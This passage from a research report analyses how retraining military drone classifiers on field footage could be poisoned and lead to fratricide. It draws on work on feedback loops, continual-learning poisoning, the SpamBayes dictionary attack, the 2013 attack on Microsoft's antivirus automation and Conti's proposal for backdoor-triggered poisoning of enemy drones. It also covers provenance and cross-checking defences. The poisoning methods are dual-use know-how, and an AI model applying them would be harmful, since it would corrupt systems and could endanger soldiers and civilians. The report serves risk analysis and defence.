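To find the condition for settling, write r for g(1 − c). If the rate settles at some value e*, another round must leave it unchanged, so e* = e0 + r × e*, which gives e* = e0 / (1 − r). Subtracting this from the first formula gives

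e(next) − e* = r × (e(now) − e*)

Each round multiplies the error rate's distance from e* by r, so the rate settles only if r is below 1. With g = 3, people must correct more than two thirds of the errors to keep r below 1. In the example with 30 misreported vehicles, analysts found 6, or 20%, so r would be 2.4. The formula can't hold indefinitely in that case, because no rate can exceed 100%. It is useful mainly for judging whether a small error rate will grow.

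The error rate can stabilize at an unsafe level. When people correct 70% of the errors, the rate eventually stops rising, but at ten times what it would be if the model's errors never entered its training set.

It is uncertain whether g would exceed 1 in practice. A model that only repeated the labels in its training data, in the same proportions, would have a g of at most 1. For g to be higher, something has to give the errors extra weight, and the way the drone stores footage could do that. Suppose the drone misreports 10 of 1,000 similar friendly trucks, follows those 10 and stores three recordings of each, but stores only one recording of each of the other 990. The wrong labels then make up 30 of 1,020 recordings, or 2.9%, instead of 1%. If the next model repeats that proportion, g is close to 3. However, a single self-labelled mistake hardly moved the two-feature model, so g may not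 be large.

### What policing and lending models show

The best-known study of such a loop, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), models software that divides one officer's time between two areas according to past crime records. The officer adds new records only where the software sends them. The researchers represent the records as red and black balls in an urn. Drawing a red ball sends the officer to area A, and finding a crime there adds another red ball.

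In an urn model of predictive policing, officers are assumed to find crime at its true rate, so every record is accurate. The feedback loop between patrols and records still misallocates patrols. If two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run division of patrols is random and depends on the records the software started with. If the rates are 10% and 11%, all the patrols eventually go to the area with the 11% rate. In a simulation based on data from Oakland, California, an accurate split would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the busier of two areas, but the model eventually sent all of them there.

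Reports from residents, which don't depend on where police patrol, reduced the error but didn't remove it. Ensign and colleagues removed it in the urn model by discarding records in proportion to how often police patrolled each area. If police go to one area 90% of the time, the system drops 90% of the crimes they discover there. When the researchers applied this correction to a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, its predictions hovered around the correct ratio but remained noisy.

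These results come from calculations and simulations, not measurements from a real city. The closest military parallel is a drone that returns to the roads where it last reported enemies. The policing correction would help with the excess of recordings from those roads, but it assumes the records are accurate, so it can't fix the label on a friendly truck marked "hostile".

Lending involves a different kind of feedback, because a prediction can change the outcome itself. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative and give ε × β / γ < 1 as the condition for repeated retraining to settle down. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss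 changes, and γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The product ε × β / γ has the same role as g(1 − c) in the drone formula.

If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is always 0 when the model's prediction is at least one half and always 1 when it is lower, so successive models alternate between predicting 1 and 0 forever. An enemy could produce a similar cycle by abandoning the friendly paint once the drone treats it as hostile, then using it again once a retrained model treats it as friendly. Each new model would be wrong about the next batch of data even though it fit the last one.

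When retraining does settle, the result is a "performatively stable" model, one that retraining on its own data would leave unchanged. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes such a model as shaping the data so that its predictions look optimal in hindsight. A drone could fit that description while killing friendly crews if everyone it kills is logged as an enemy. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a stable model is also close to the best achievable one, but they judge "best" by recorded outcomes, so the guarantee offers no protection if those records are wrong.

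The theory assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same kind of data, which would not be true if the enemy changed tactics. It also requires a loss with a single well-defined minimum, which deep networks generally lack.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies an update with the same form as the drone formula and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about strong feedback than earlier work.

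f(next) = (α × f* + β × f(now)) / (1 + δ)

The stable signal f* is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video on a website. Its strength is α, and β now stands for the strength of the feedback. Engineers choose the penalty δ, which discourages large scores. The scores settle when |β| < 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can control any positive feedback.

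The scores settle on a rescaled version of f*. Retraining recovers the correct ranking of videos but not their true values, which is enough for a website that only needs to decide what to show first. A drone compares each score with a fixed threshold of 0.8, so it could rank every friendly truck below every enemy and still report some of the friendly ones. If the enemy can get disguised trucks into every batch whatever the model does, retraining will converge on a pattern that includes them.

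Hardt shows how to estimate the strength of feedback from three successive models. In the table's bottom row, the rate rises by 1.5 percentage points and then by 2.25. Dividing the second rise by the first gives 1.5, the value of g(1 − c). The method works only if the outside signal and the feedback stay constant between rounds, which is a poor assumption in wartime. An army would also need the actual false-hostile rates, not the 0.6% recorded in its own log.

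### One corrupted batch

Engineers who retrain a drone's model may use only the newest batch of footage, to save time or because they no longer have the older footage. Researchers call this continual learning and call each batch a task. Training on the new batch can erase what the model learned from earlier ones, a problem known as forgetting.

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, tested an attacker with access to one batch of training data but not to the model or any other batch. The attacker applies ordinary distortions such as blur and leaves every label correct. In the "bait" version, the attacker distorts only half of the classes in the batch, so the model can use the distortion as a shortcut to tell those classes from the others.

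In one experiment, researchers divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and poisoned the third task. With a continual-learning method called Learning without Forgetting (LwF), final accuracy on the two earlier tasks fell from 62.3% to 43.8%. Accuracy on the two later tasks, whose data they had not altered, fell from 63.9% to 50.2%. When they instead trained a network on all the classes together, the same poisoning left accuracy on the other classes almost unchanged.

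A single week's footage could create such a shortcut if the drone filmed all the hostile vehicles through haze and the friendly ones in clear air. Engineers might not notice, because they usually test on pictures held back from the same batch, with the same haze. Pawlak and colleagues found that the poisoned networks did reasonably well on such a test and much worse on clean pictures.

The attack worked only when the attacker distorted a large part of the batch, and distorting 80% of the pictures in the affected classes was much less effective than distorting all of them. Its effect also depended on the learning method. A second method, EWC, was only 18.2% accurate across all ten classes even without an attack, and one of the attacks barely changed that figure. Storing clean examples from earlier tasks and mixing them into training largely counters the attack.

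### Attacks that continue through many updates

An enemy could influence one training batch after another. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) ask which attacks of this kind a defender can provably withstand. They study regularisation-based learning, in which each update fits the model to the new batch while penalising changes from the previous model. A stronger penalty preserves more old knowledge but slows adaptation.

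Attacks can be classified by frequency, size and pattern. A frequent attack poisons a fixed share of all batches, while an infrequent one poisons only a limited number. An unbounded attack's budget per batch grows at least in proportion to the total number of batches, and a bounded attack's budget grows more slowly. A shifted attack pushes the data in a particular direction on average, whereas the changes in a non-shifted attack average out to zero.

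| Frequency | Size | Pattern | What Hu and Duan prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee that the model converges on the truth |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | No guarantee |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | Convergence with a suitable defence |
| Frequent | Bounded | Not shifted | Convergence, which a suitable defence speeds up |

Disguised trucks in every batch fit the first row. The proof uses a model that learns only one number. Suppose the true value is 10, the model starts at 0, and the attacker adds 2 to the data in every batch. Each update combines the model's old value with the new data.

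new value = k × old value + (1 − k) × (10 + 2)

The penalty determines k, the weight on the old value. If k is always one half, the model moves from 0 to 6, 9, 10.5 and 11.25, and approaches 12. If k is always 1, the attacker has no effect, but the model stays at 0. Changing k from one batch to the next doesn't help the defender, because any sequence that eventually removes the starting error also brings in the attacker's full 2.

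According to Hu and Duan, the difficulty arises because such an attack looks statistically the same as a real change in the data. An army has this problem whenever it sees trucks in new paint, since the enemy may have disguised its trucks or an ally may have repainted its own.

Large non-shifted attacks also defeat the learner, because averaging can't remove enough of their noise. Averaging over 100 batches reduces the variance of random noise by a factor of 100 at best. If the variance of the attacker's noise grows as fast as the number of batches, that growth cancels the benefit of averaging.

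One proposed defence against infrequent attacks compares consecutive updates and discards those that look abnormal. This provably works in linear regression when the attacker changes only labels. In tests on two sets of photographs, with 10 of 100 tasks poisoned, the method detected every attack. If the attack is frequent noise that averages out, discarding batches would leave almost nothing to learn from, so a second defence adjusts the penalty to make the model less sensitive to the features the attacker can exploit most.

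The negative result shows that for some problems, no regularisation-based method can guarantee convergence. It doesn't show that every such system will fail, and it doesn't cover a learner with a trusted source of labels, which could reveal the attacker's 2 directly. The attacker in the theory knows the current model and data and tries to make the model worse in general, while a battlefield enemy would know less and might want to cause one particular error.

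The theorem does not account for memory of old examples, which had mixed results in the experiments. A method that stores clean examples resisted infrequent shifted attacks better than the standard regularisation method, but did significantly worse against frequent noise.

### How an error spreads through a group of drones

The experiments above each follow a single learner, so this account of how an error could spread through a fleet is inferred, not tested. The simplest route is a shared model. If forty drones receive the same update, all forty acquire the same error. They also become much less useful as checks on one another. Three drones whose errors are independent, each with a false-hostile rate of 1%, would all misreport the same friendly truck about once in a million cases. If they run the same model and see the truck from similar angles, they could all misreport it nearly once in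 a hundred.

Drones with separate models can still pass on errors through shared training data. Suppose one drone in a group of ten has a false-hostile rate of 11% and the other nine have a rate of 1%, so the average is 2%. With e0 = 1% and g(1 − c) = 1.5, retraining each drone on its own data would raise the worst drone's rate to 17.5% and the others' to 2.5%. If all ten train on the pooled data instead, they all reach 4%. The average is 4% either way, but pooling leaves the worst drone much safer than separate retraining would, while making the other nine more dangerous. It also removes the outlier that a maintenance crew would probably have noticed.

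Sharing can also change the feedback. It helps if another unit recognises the truck and corrects the label, which raises c. But if two drones run the same model and the log counts the second drone's report as independent confirmation, the error enters the training data twice, with more apparent support, and g goes up.

### When correct labels damp the loop

Even a modest, steady supply of fresh, correct labels can stop the drift. Hardt works this out for language models that train partly on text from their predecessors. If 20% of each round's data is fresh and correct and the latest model produced the rest, each round leaves 80% of the remaining error. After ten rounds, about 11% of the original error is left.

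That calculation assumes that engineers discard the older data. If they keep everything and add the same mixture each round, the old errors stay in the archive and each round's fresh labels make up a smaller share of it. If the archive starts at the size of one round's additions, about 66% of the error would remain after ten rounds, and reducing it to 11% would take roughly 100,000 rounds.

Stored examples have been found to protect a model against one bad batch, but whether they help depends on who labelled them. Pictures of friendly vehicles that people have verified are worth keeping and mixing into every update. Old pseudo-labels, which a model assigned, can preserve errors that fresh data should remove. Engineers can separate the two only if the archive records where each label came from.

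Fresh labels also have to cover the vehicles that the model gets wrong. Checking another thousand trucks that the drone correctly ignored would leave the labels on the 24 destroyed vehicles in the log unchanged. Analysts would need to re-examine a random sample of the vehicles the drone reported as hostile, including destroyed ones, using stored footage and the positions of friendly units at the time.

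Some of those cases will remain uncertain. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* separates patients with known outcomes from uncertain ones, and for the uncertain ones it uses experts' estimates of what would have happened. Analysts could do the same with destroyed vehicles, marking their judgements as estimates. They would have to judge without seeing the model's classification. Otherwise, some of their labels would only repeat it, and the real value of c would be lower than the value estimated from the log.

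## Has this happened, and how plausible is it in war?

Attackers have turned civilian security systems against the things those systems protect, both in experiments and, in 2013, in a real attack on Microsoft's antivirus service. There is much less evidence about weapons. Several military writers warn that corrupted training data could lead to fratricide, but they cite no incident in which it did. Much of the case for doubting that this could happen in war comes from research on enemies who try to hide, which is harder than trying to be seen.

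### Security filters that blocked legitimate traffic

In the mid-2000s, researchers were building systems to stop computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. The systems watched network traffic, identified a pattern typical of a new worm (its signature), and blocked whatever matched it without human approval. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) showed that an attacker could make such a system block the traffic of the network it was guarding. They named the attack after allergies, in which the immune system reacts to something harmless.

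*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes how the attack worked on Autograph, which derived its blocking rules from the traffic of suspicious machines. The attacker's machine first misbehaved enough for Autograph to mark it as suspicious. It then sent traffic that resembled legitimate requests, and Autograph produced rules against those. Autograph had correctly identified the machine as suspicious but misjudged which parts of its behaviour were dangerous. The drone's engineers could make the same mistake if a truck in friendly paint opens fire and they treat the paint as a sign of hostility.

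Nelson and colleagues tested padded spam emails on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They trained it on 10,000 emails, half of them spam. The attack emails always entered the training data correctly labeled as spam. In the simplest version, each one contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. A version with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups, worked better because these words included slang and misspellings. With 101 such emails, about 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

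The NIST taxonomy describes these attackers as knowing the filter's training data, but the dictionary version of the attack only required them to know which language their victims wrote in.

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that the word is more typical of spam.

score = (H × s) / (H × s + S × h)

S and H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and s and h are the numbers of each that contain the word. The table applies the formula before and after the 101 attack emails arrive, using three invented words that are each initially ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. It leaves out a small adjustment that SpamBayes makes for words that are rare in the training set.

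| Word (illustration) | Legitimate emails with it | Spam emails with it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Common | 2,000 | 200 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Less common | 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Rare | 20 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6. After the attack, the less common word falls in that range and no longer counts in an email's favour, while the rare word counts heavily against it. The common word's score barely changes, because 2,000 legitimate emails outweigh 101 attack emails. For a drone, the equivalent of the rare word is an ally's unusual vehicle with only a handful of recordings in the archive.

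The 1% figure understates the size of the attack. When the Usenet attack made up 2% of the emails, it contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original training mail. A truck can't carry every friendly feature at once, so the percentage is a poor guide to how many disguised trucks an enemy would need.

A second version of the attack targeted one particular email, which is closer to what an enemy might want. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who tries to stop a customer from receiving rival bids by sending the customer spam containing the rivals' names and products. They tested the method on 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails, using 300 attack emails and an inbox of 5,000. When the attackers could guess 30% of the words in the target email, the filter changed its classification in 60% of cases. By analogy, an enemy that wanted one allied unit's vehicles to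 look hostile might not have to copy them exactly.

### The attack on Microsoft

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson program and a small utility as malicious. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) says that the errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. Its engineers then discovered that someone had fed hundreds of specially made files into its automated systems the day before.

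An antivirus company receives far more suspicious files than people can examine, so software collects and classifies them, generates a signature for the malicious ones and sends it to customers. This amounts to field retraining with very little human involvement. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), the slides from the same Microsoft team's talk, describes how the attacker took harmless programs and inserted fragments of the patterns that antivirus companies use to recognise malware. About 300 of these altered files reached the industry in the weeks from 6 March. Microsoft's system took them for disguised malware, but it based its signature on a part of the file that the attacker had left unchanged, so the signature also matched the original, harmless program.

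This is the closest real event to the drone example. The altered file had some features of malware and some of a legitimate program, just as the disguised truck has an enemy hull and friendly paint. In both cases, the update makes the system treat the harmless features as signs of a threat. Microsoft's error was easier to fix because its system produced explicit signatures, so engineers could find and withdraw the faulty one, whereas a wrong rule in a neural network is spread over millions of weights.

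Microsoft also discovered the problem quickly. *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, a 2015 Reuters investigation carried by the Australian technology outlet iTnews, reports that many customers called to complain about the printer error, and that Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's malware research, found the cause in about six hours. If an army's drone destroyed one of its own trucks, the army could not rely on the crew to report the mistake.

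The attacks continued after the fix. Beginning on 29 April, someone submitted about 2,000 junk files designed to test a different weakness, and the files nearly caused another false detection. Two of the crafted files ended up in the August test set of AV-Test, a company that compares antivirus products. Batchelder and Jia point out that this rewarded companies for useless detections. If an army drew its test pictures from the same field archive as its training pictures, a new model could likewise get credit for repeating the archive's mistakes.

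Batchelder and Jia interpret both waves as attempts to learn how the automation worked. They describe deliberately using this method against one chosen victim as a future possibility. When they searched the previous three months for signs that someone had already tried it, they found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

### Labels that companies copied from each other

Antivirus companies share files and their verdicts on them, so when one company makes an error, others can copy it. In 2010, the Russian company Kaspersky Lab tested this openly by reporting harmless files as malicious to VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files and shares information about them with security companies. iTnews reports that there were 10 files, and that as many as 14 companies declared all of them dangerous within a week and a half. Kaspersky Lab (2015) says there were 20 files, and that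 flagging them could not hurt anyone because they were useless as well as harmless.

Boris Sharov, chief executive of Kaspersky's Russian competitor Dr.Web, told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had run a similar test. It sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and made clear that they were harmless. He said seven antivirus products flagged the files anyway, and a week later half of the products did, although Dr.Web had never flagged them itself. Sharov's word is the only evidence for these figures, but the pattern agrees with Kaspersky's result.

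If one company flags a file and 13 others copy its verdict, those 13 add no evidence, but another company that sees all 14 flags might conclude that the evidence is overwhelming. Drones that run the same model create the same false impression when they confirm one another's reports.

Two unnamed former employees also told Reuters that Kaspersky Lab had for more than ten years secretly tricked competitors into flagging important harmless files, and that its co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks. The method they described resembles the one used on Microsoft. Kaspersky Lab called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said that an unknown source had attacked it in the same way in 2012. Sharov also doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked other companies.

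Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident, and Batchelder had told his staff not to look for the culprit. The chief operating officer of Avast, another antivirus company that had found doctored files, suspected malware writers of playing a prank on the industry. The attack on Microsoft did happen, and Microsoft has described it, but Kaspersky's involvement in any such attack remains an allegation that Kaspersky denies.

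### Why silence about weapons is weak evidence

Three recent publications explicitly connect AI errors with fratricide: Conti's post for the Lieber Institute, Hershkovitz's memorandum, and *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an article in Small Wars Journal by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic. None identifies a weapon that attacked its own side because of poisoned data or retraining. The only real fratricide in Ruzic's article is the loss of the British Tornado, which involved neither.

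The less likely the public would be to hear of such a case, the weaker this silence is as evidence that none has happened. As an arbitrary starting point, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that it has happened at least once. Hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 2% if the public would learn of such a case nine times out of ten, but only to about 18% if the public would learn of it one time in ten.

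An attack of this kind would probably not be made public. An attacker who followed Conti's proposal would want to keep the operation secret, and the victim might not know about it. Hershkovitz expects gradual damage from poisoning to look like natural drift, and he notes that errors in a satellite classifier could go unnoticed for months because it is hard to check on the ground what the satellite saw. A force that did discover the cause would have a strong reason to keep it secret, since the enemy would learn from an announcement that the method had worked.

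Such information can come out slowly even without military secrecy, as it did after the antivirus attacks. Microsoft presented its findings in October 2013, seven months after the printer incident. Kaspersky Lab says that leading antivirus companies met privately that month to compare what they knew about the previous year's attacks. In 2015 it was still unclear who had carried them out.

Secrecy doesn't make it more likely that a weapon has already failed in this way. The public doesn't know how often armies retrain their drones' models, and an army that rarely retrains them gives an enemy few opportunities to influence them, however secretive it is.

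### What the military warnings rest on

Conti proposes American poisoning operations that would, among other things, corrupt an adversary's drones so that they misidentify American vehicles. The operations would start in peacetime, before the systems reach the battlefield. He considers a compromised engineer inside the adversary's programme the surest method, but also the most difficult and the riskiest. His alternatives are to add small distortions gradually or to plant a backdoor. He thinks American systems are vulnerable to similar attacks because they rely on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived datasets.

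These methods mainly involve access to people or stored data. Conti mentions camouflage and decoys only in combination with poisoned data, so he doesn't consider how an enemy could poison a model by driving past its sensors. He does point out that an army that loses confidence in its targeting software may return to slower human decisions. Either method could cause this, and the attacker would gain even if the software never killed anyone by mistake. The attackers in the spam experiment had a comparable goal, since a user who gets too many false alarms will turn the filter off and see all the spam.

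Hershkovitz is more concerned with the supply chain. Defence and intelligence agencies often take a public model and train it further for their own purposes, so an attacker who corrupts the public model can influence a secret one without breaking into a classified network. An attacker could plausibly reach a drone's classifier this way. This route matters more if engineers retrain only the last layer of a public network, because the picture-poisoning attacks worked best in that situation.

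Hershkovitz's evidence for fratricide is weaker. His sources include Conti's post, which reports no incident, and a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, which deals only with hiding objects. He also cites a well-known experiment in which researchers put stickers on a stop sign and a vision model classified it as a speed-limit sign. He presents it as an illustration of how a simple pattern can activate "latent poisoning", but it was an evasion attack, since the researchers had changed the sign and not the training data.

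Ruzic's article describes an invented near miss. A system that combines radar, thermal and overhead images classifies a convoy as hostile with 92% confidence, and the operators, who have only seconds to decide, accept its recommendation. Just before they fire, another unit identifies the convoy over a delayed voice link as allied troops in unmarked vehicles acquired during the fighting. The misclassification results from a gap in the training data. The article mentions poisoning only as one of the threats that testers should look for.

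Ruzic does, however, explain why an enemy might attempt this. He expects a single such strike to make coalition partners suspend joint operations and review intelligence sharing, and to create political pressure at home to withdraw. If he is right, an enemy wouldn't need a large rise in the false-hostile rate. One incident at the right moment could help it more than destroying many vehicles. This is a strong argument about motive, but it is little evidence that the enemy could cause such an incident.

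### Hiding from the camera

The most detailed sceptical work is the RAND study. Zhang and colleagues imagine an American force that uses AI to search for a valuable enemy asset with optical cameras, radar images and intercepted signals. The enemy can hide the asset or deceive the searchers with decoys, but they examine only hiding and leave decoys for future work.

Zhang and colleagues trained a simple network to recognise small photographs with 73% accuracy, then digitally altered the photographs to fool it. Accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker knew everything about the network, and to 18% when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. An enemy that could edit the images could therefore cause many recognition errors even without inside knowledge.

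Doing the same thing to a real vehicle was much harder. The researchers printed colourful patterns designed to confuse three detection models, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. Digital versions of the patterns had reduced detection almost to zero. The printed ones disrupted the models when the drone was at about 100 feet (30 metres), but stopped working above that because the camera could not resolve the details. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the patterns would have to be at least the size of football fields to work at the distances from which military aircraft normally watch.

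Even if a disguise fooled the system in 99% of video frames, the system would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough for software to track it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects are less of a risk to the US military than academic research suggests.

Part of this conclusion also applies to poisoning. The poisoned pictures in most laboratory attacks contain faint, computer-calculated patterns that a camera high above a muddy truck is unlikely to record. The RAND experiment is therefore good evidence that painting a calculated pattern or a small trigger on a vehicle is unlikely to work. It is much weaker evidence against attacks that rely on ordinary paint, large markings or the shape of a captured hull, which remain visible from much further away.

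### An enemy who needs only to be seen

Video makes it harder for a vehicle to hide, but it helps an enemy who wants its trucks in the training data. At 30 frames per second, a truck that gives itself away in 1 frame out of 100 supplies a usable picture every 3.3 seconds. The enemy also doesn't need to fool the drone at that moment. In the running example, the disguise affects the model only after analysts have seen through it and labelled the truck "hostile".

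Zhang and colleagues treat retraining as the cure for such tricks, and one of their experiments shows its appeal. They trained a model to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in radar images, then simulated corner reflectors on the vehicles. These cheap metal shapes return a strong radar signal and appear as bright spots. The model's score on a standard measure of finding and identifying vehicles correctly fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene made no difference. After the researchers retrained the model on images with reflectors, it scored 56%.

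Against a hiding enemy, this is a complete success. But the experiment did not divide the vehicles into friendly and hostile, and a reflector was not evidence that a vehicle was of any particular type. In a field archive, every vehicle with a reflector might be hostile. A model retrained on that archive could score just as well on the enemy's vehicles while learning that a bright spot means "hostile", which would endanger a friendly truck with a reflector. The RAND score would not reveal this, because it measures how well the model recognises the vehicles in the test.

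The study's other advice, to react quickly, makes careful labelling harder. In the electronic warfare of the Second World War, each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radio and radar equipment, and the study concludes from this that the side which reacts faster gains an advantage. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and that a software update can then go out within hours. That pace may well be right for correcting a model that misses enemies, but it is far too fast for the official inquiries that might correct a false label, which have taken more than a year.

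The study also recommends combining several sensors, which helps against both kinds of enemy as long as the disguise is incomplete. Paint may make an enemy vehicle look friendly to a camera while a radar image still shows an enemy hull. If the enemy drives captured friendly trucks, all the sensors will identify them as friendly, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look more certain.

People provide another safeguard in the RAND scenario by reviewing every detection before anyone acts on it. Zhang and colleagues recognise that an enemy could use decoys to overwhelm these reviewers until they ignored the system. Tired reviewers would also correct fewer labels before the next retraining.

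### Secret archives and cheaper methods

Armies don't publish their training data, which makes it hard for an attacker to calculate the most effective poison. This secrecy is less of an obstacle to an enemy whose trucks are being filmed, because the army itself collects the images for its archive. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes also worked without access to the victim's mail. But Nelson and colleagues assumed that the victim would regularly retrain on the mail it received, including the attacker's, and a wartime enemy can't count on anything similar. It won't know whether the drone stored the picture, how an analyst labelled it, when the next update is due, or whether engineers have added enough images of friendly vehicles to cancel the picture's effect.

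This uncertainty makes a planned campaign unattractive when easier methods work faster. A decoy can waste a missile immediately, and jamming identification signals could lead to friendly fire before anyone retrains a model. Zhang and colleagues also consider ordinary methods more practical than adversarial attacks, and in Strom's simulation disguise took much less effort than poisoning.

Having easier methods available makes an enemy less likely to poison a model deliberately through its sensors, but the enemy can still do so by accident. If it paints its trucks to get past a checkpoint, pictures of them may later distort a model retrained on them, with no further effort by the enemy. The easier methods may even make accidental poisoning more likely, because they include the disguises and decoys that end up in the archive.

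Another sceptical argument is that AI adds nothing new to an old problem. Zhang and colleagues take this view of radar images, because the transmitters that could deceive an AI system would also deceive a human analyst. People also overreact as a retrained model does. Soldiers ambushed from a truck in friendly colours may fire at the next friendly truck they see.

The argument is convincing for a single deception, but retraining can spread the reaction further and make it harder to undo. A nervous crew affects only the vehicles it meets, and its commander can tell it that the enemy has stopped using the disguise. A model update makes every drone that receives it react the same way, including drones in areas where the disguise never appeared, and their operators may not know that anything has changed. Similarly, in the printer incident, one automatic decision about a few hundred files caused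 errors on hundreds of thousands of customers' computers.

These arguments make a deliberate campaign to cause fratricide through field retraining look unlikely, at least for an enemy without an insider. Retraining could also cause fratricide without the enemy intending it. That would take only ordinary tactics and mistakes, but there is no public record from which to estimate how often the two occur together.

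### Responsibility for the strike

If a manipulated drone kills the wrong people, both the side that manipulated it and the side that used it may bear some responsibility. Conti discusses only the manipulator. He argues that American law would allow the government to poison a foreign system as a covert action, which requires a formal presidential finding and notice to Congress. He does not consider the law of armed conflict binding on such an operation in peacetime, but he recommends following its principles as a matter of policy.

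Of those principles, distinction and proportionality matter most here. Distinction would limit poisoning to systems with a military purpose, such as a model that identifies military vehicles. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage. Conti accepts that poisoned data could eventually lead to a misdirected strike, so he wants planners to design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. He also warns that an adversary whose corrupted system harmed civilians might blame the United States.

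Poison planted in peacetime may take effect in wartime, when the law of armed conflict certainly applies to the strike. Who is hit then matters a great deal, because enemy soldiers are generally lawful targets. Tricking an army into destroying its own tanks is easier to defend than tricking it into destroying a bus. An attacker who poisons the model with disguised trucks has little control over which happens. If the model learns to treat a common colour or type of truck as hostile, civilian trucks may be hit as well as military ones. Conti's condition that the trigger be narrow would be very hard to meet this way.

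The disguise may also be illegal. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) prohibits using an opponent's military emblems or uniforms during attacks or to shield military operations. An enemy bound by the treaty would break this rule if it painted the markings of the drone's side on its trucks for either use, whether or not a model later learned from the pictures.

None of this excuses the army that launched the drone. It chose to retrain on pictures the enemy could influence, decided how thoroughly to test the new model, and remains responsible for checking what it attacks. An army that knew about the risk and skipped the tests would struggle to argue that the enemy alone caused the deaths.

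It would be hard to prove that the enemy had caused such an error. Investigators would need to show that the enemy's pictures had changed the model, and rule out an analyst's mistake, an unbalanced archive or a lowered threshold as the cause. Even then, they might be unable to show that the enemy had intended the error.

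## Which defences keep corrupted examples out of training?

A recording can corrupt the drone's model if the enemy stages the scene, an intruder alters the file, an analyst mislabels it, or engineers train on it without enough friendly examples. Defences exist for each of these problems, and each defence assumes that the enemy can't do some particular thing.

### Signed records and access control

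The main official advice on protecting training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, with CISA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA, which protects American civilian networks, lists defence contractors and owners of national security systems among the sheet's intended readers.

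The sheet recommends recording provenance in a signed database that accepts additions but no deletions or silent edits. Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures make this possible. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one pixel produces a different code. A signature combines the hash with a secret key, so anyone can check which key signed the file and whether the file has changed since. The sheet also advises that whoever changes the data sign the change, and that a cropped or flipped picture get its own entry. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, engineers should abort the run and audit everything.

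All of this assumes that the key is still secret and that nobody tampered with the file before signing. An enemy who captures a drone with its key could sign false footage. An analyst with permission to edit labels could mark 50 friendly trucks "hostile" and sign every entry. Access controls reduce the number of people who could do this, and the ledger lets investigators find all 50 entries afterwards, but neither prevents it.

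A valid signature on the drone's footage shows that the file came from that drone and that nobody has altered it, but it doesn't show whether the enemy staged the scene. If the enemy drives a truck in friendly paint beneath the camera, the drone will still sign the footage. The NSA similarly warns that content credentials, which are signed records attached to a media file, can't establish on their own that the content is "true".

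The sheet contains advice and no experiments, so it doesn't show how much poisoning these measures prevent. The measures clearly work against one attack it describes. Some public image collections are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired address and replace the picture there. For one large collection, an effective attack could cost as little as $60. If the list includes a hash of each original picture, the downloader can reject the replacement. That would protect an army that trains on public photographs of vehicles, though it wouldn't help if the original photograph was misleading.

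### Second opinions and quarantine

Checking a label means asking another person or system what the vehicle was. Suppose two analysts each mistake 5% of friendly vehicles for hostile ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will mislabel the same vehicle only 2 or 3 times in every 1,000 friendly vehicles. They will disagree about another 95, which a third person can examine. But if neither analyst recognises an ally's new vehicle, they may make the same 50 mistakes, and the second check will catch none of them.

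A different kind of evidence is therefore more useful than another look at the same picture. Position reports and radar can both provide it, since paint doesn't affect them. The NSA recommends a similar check for data from the web, where a developer might trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to corrupt many sites. The method fails if the sources copy from one another, as the antivirus companies did.

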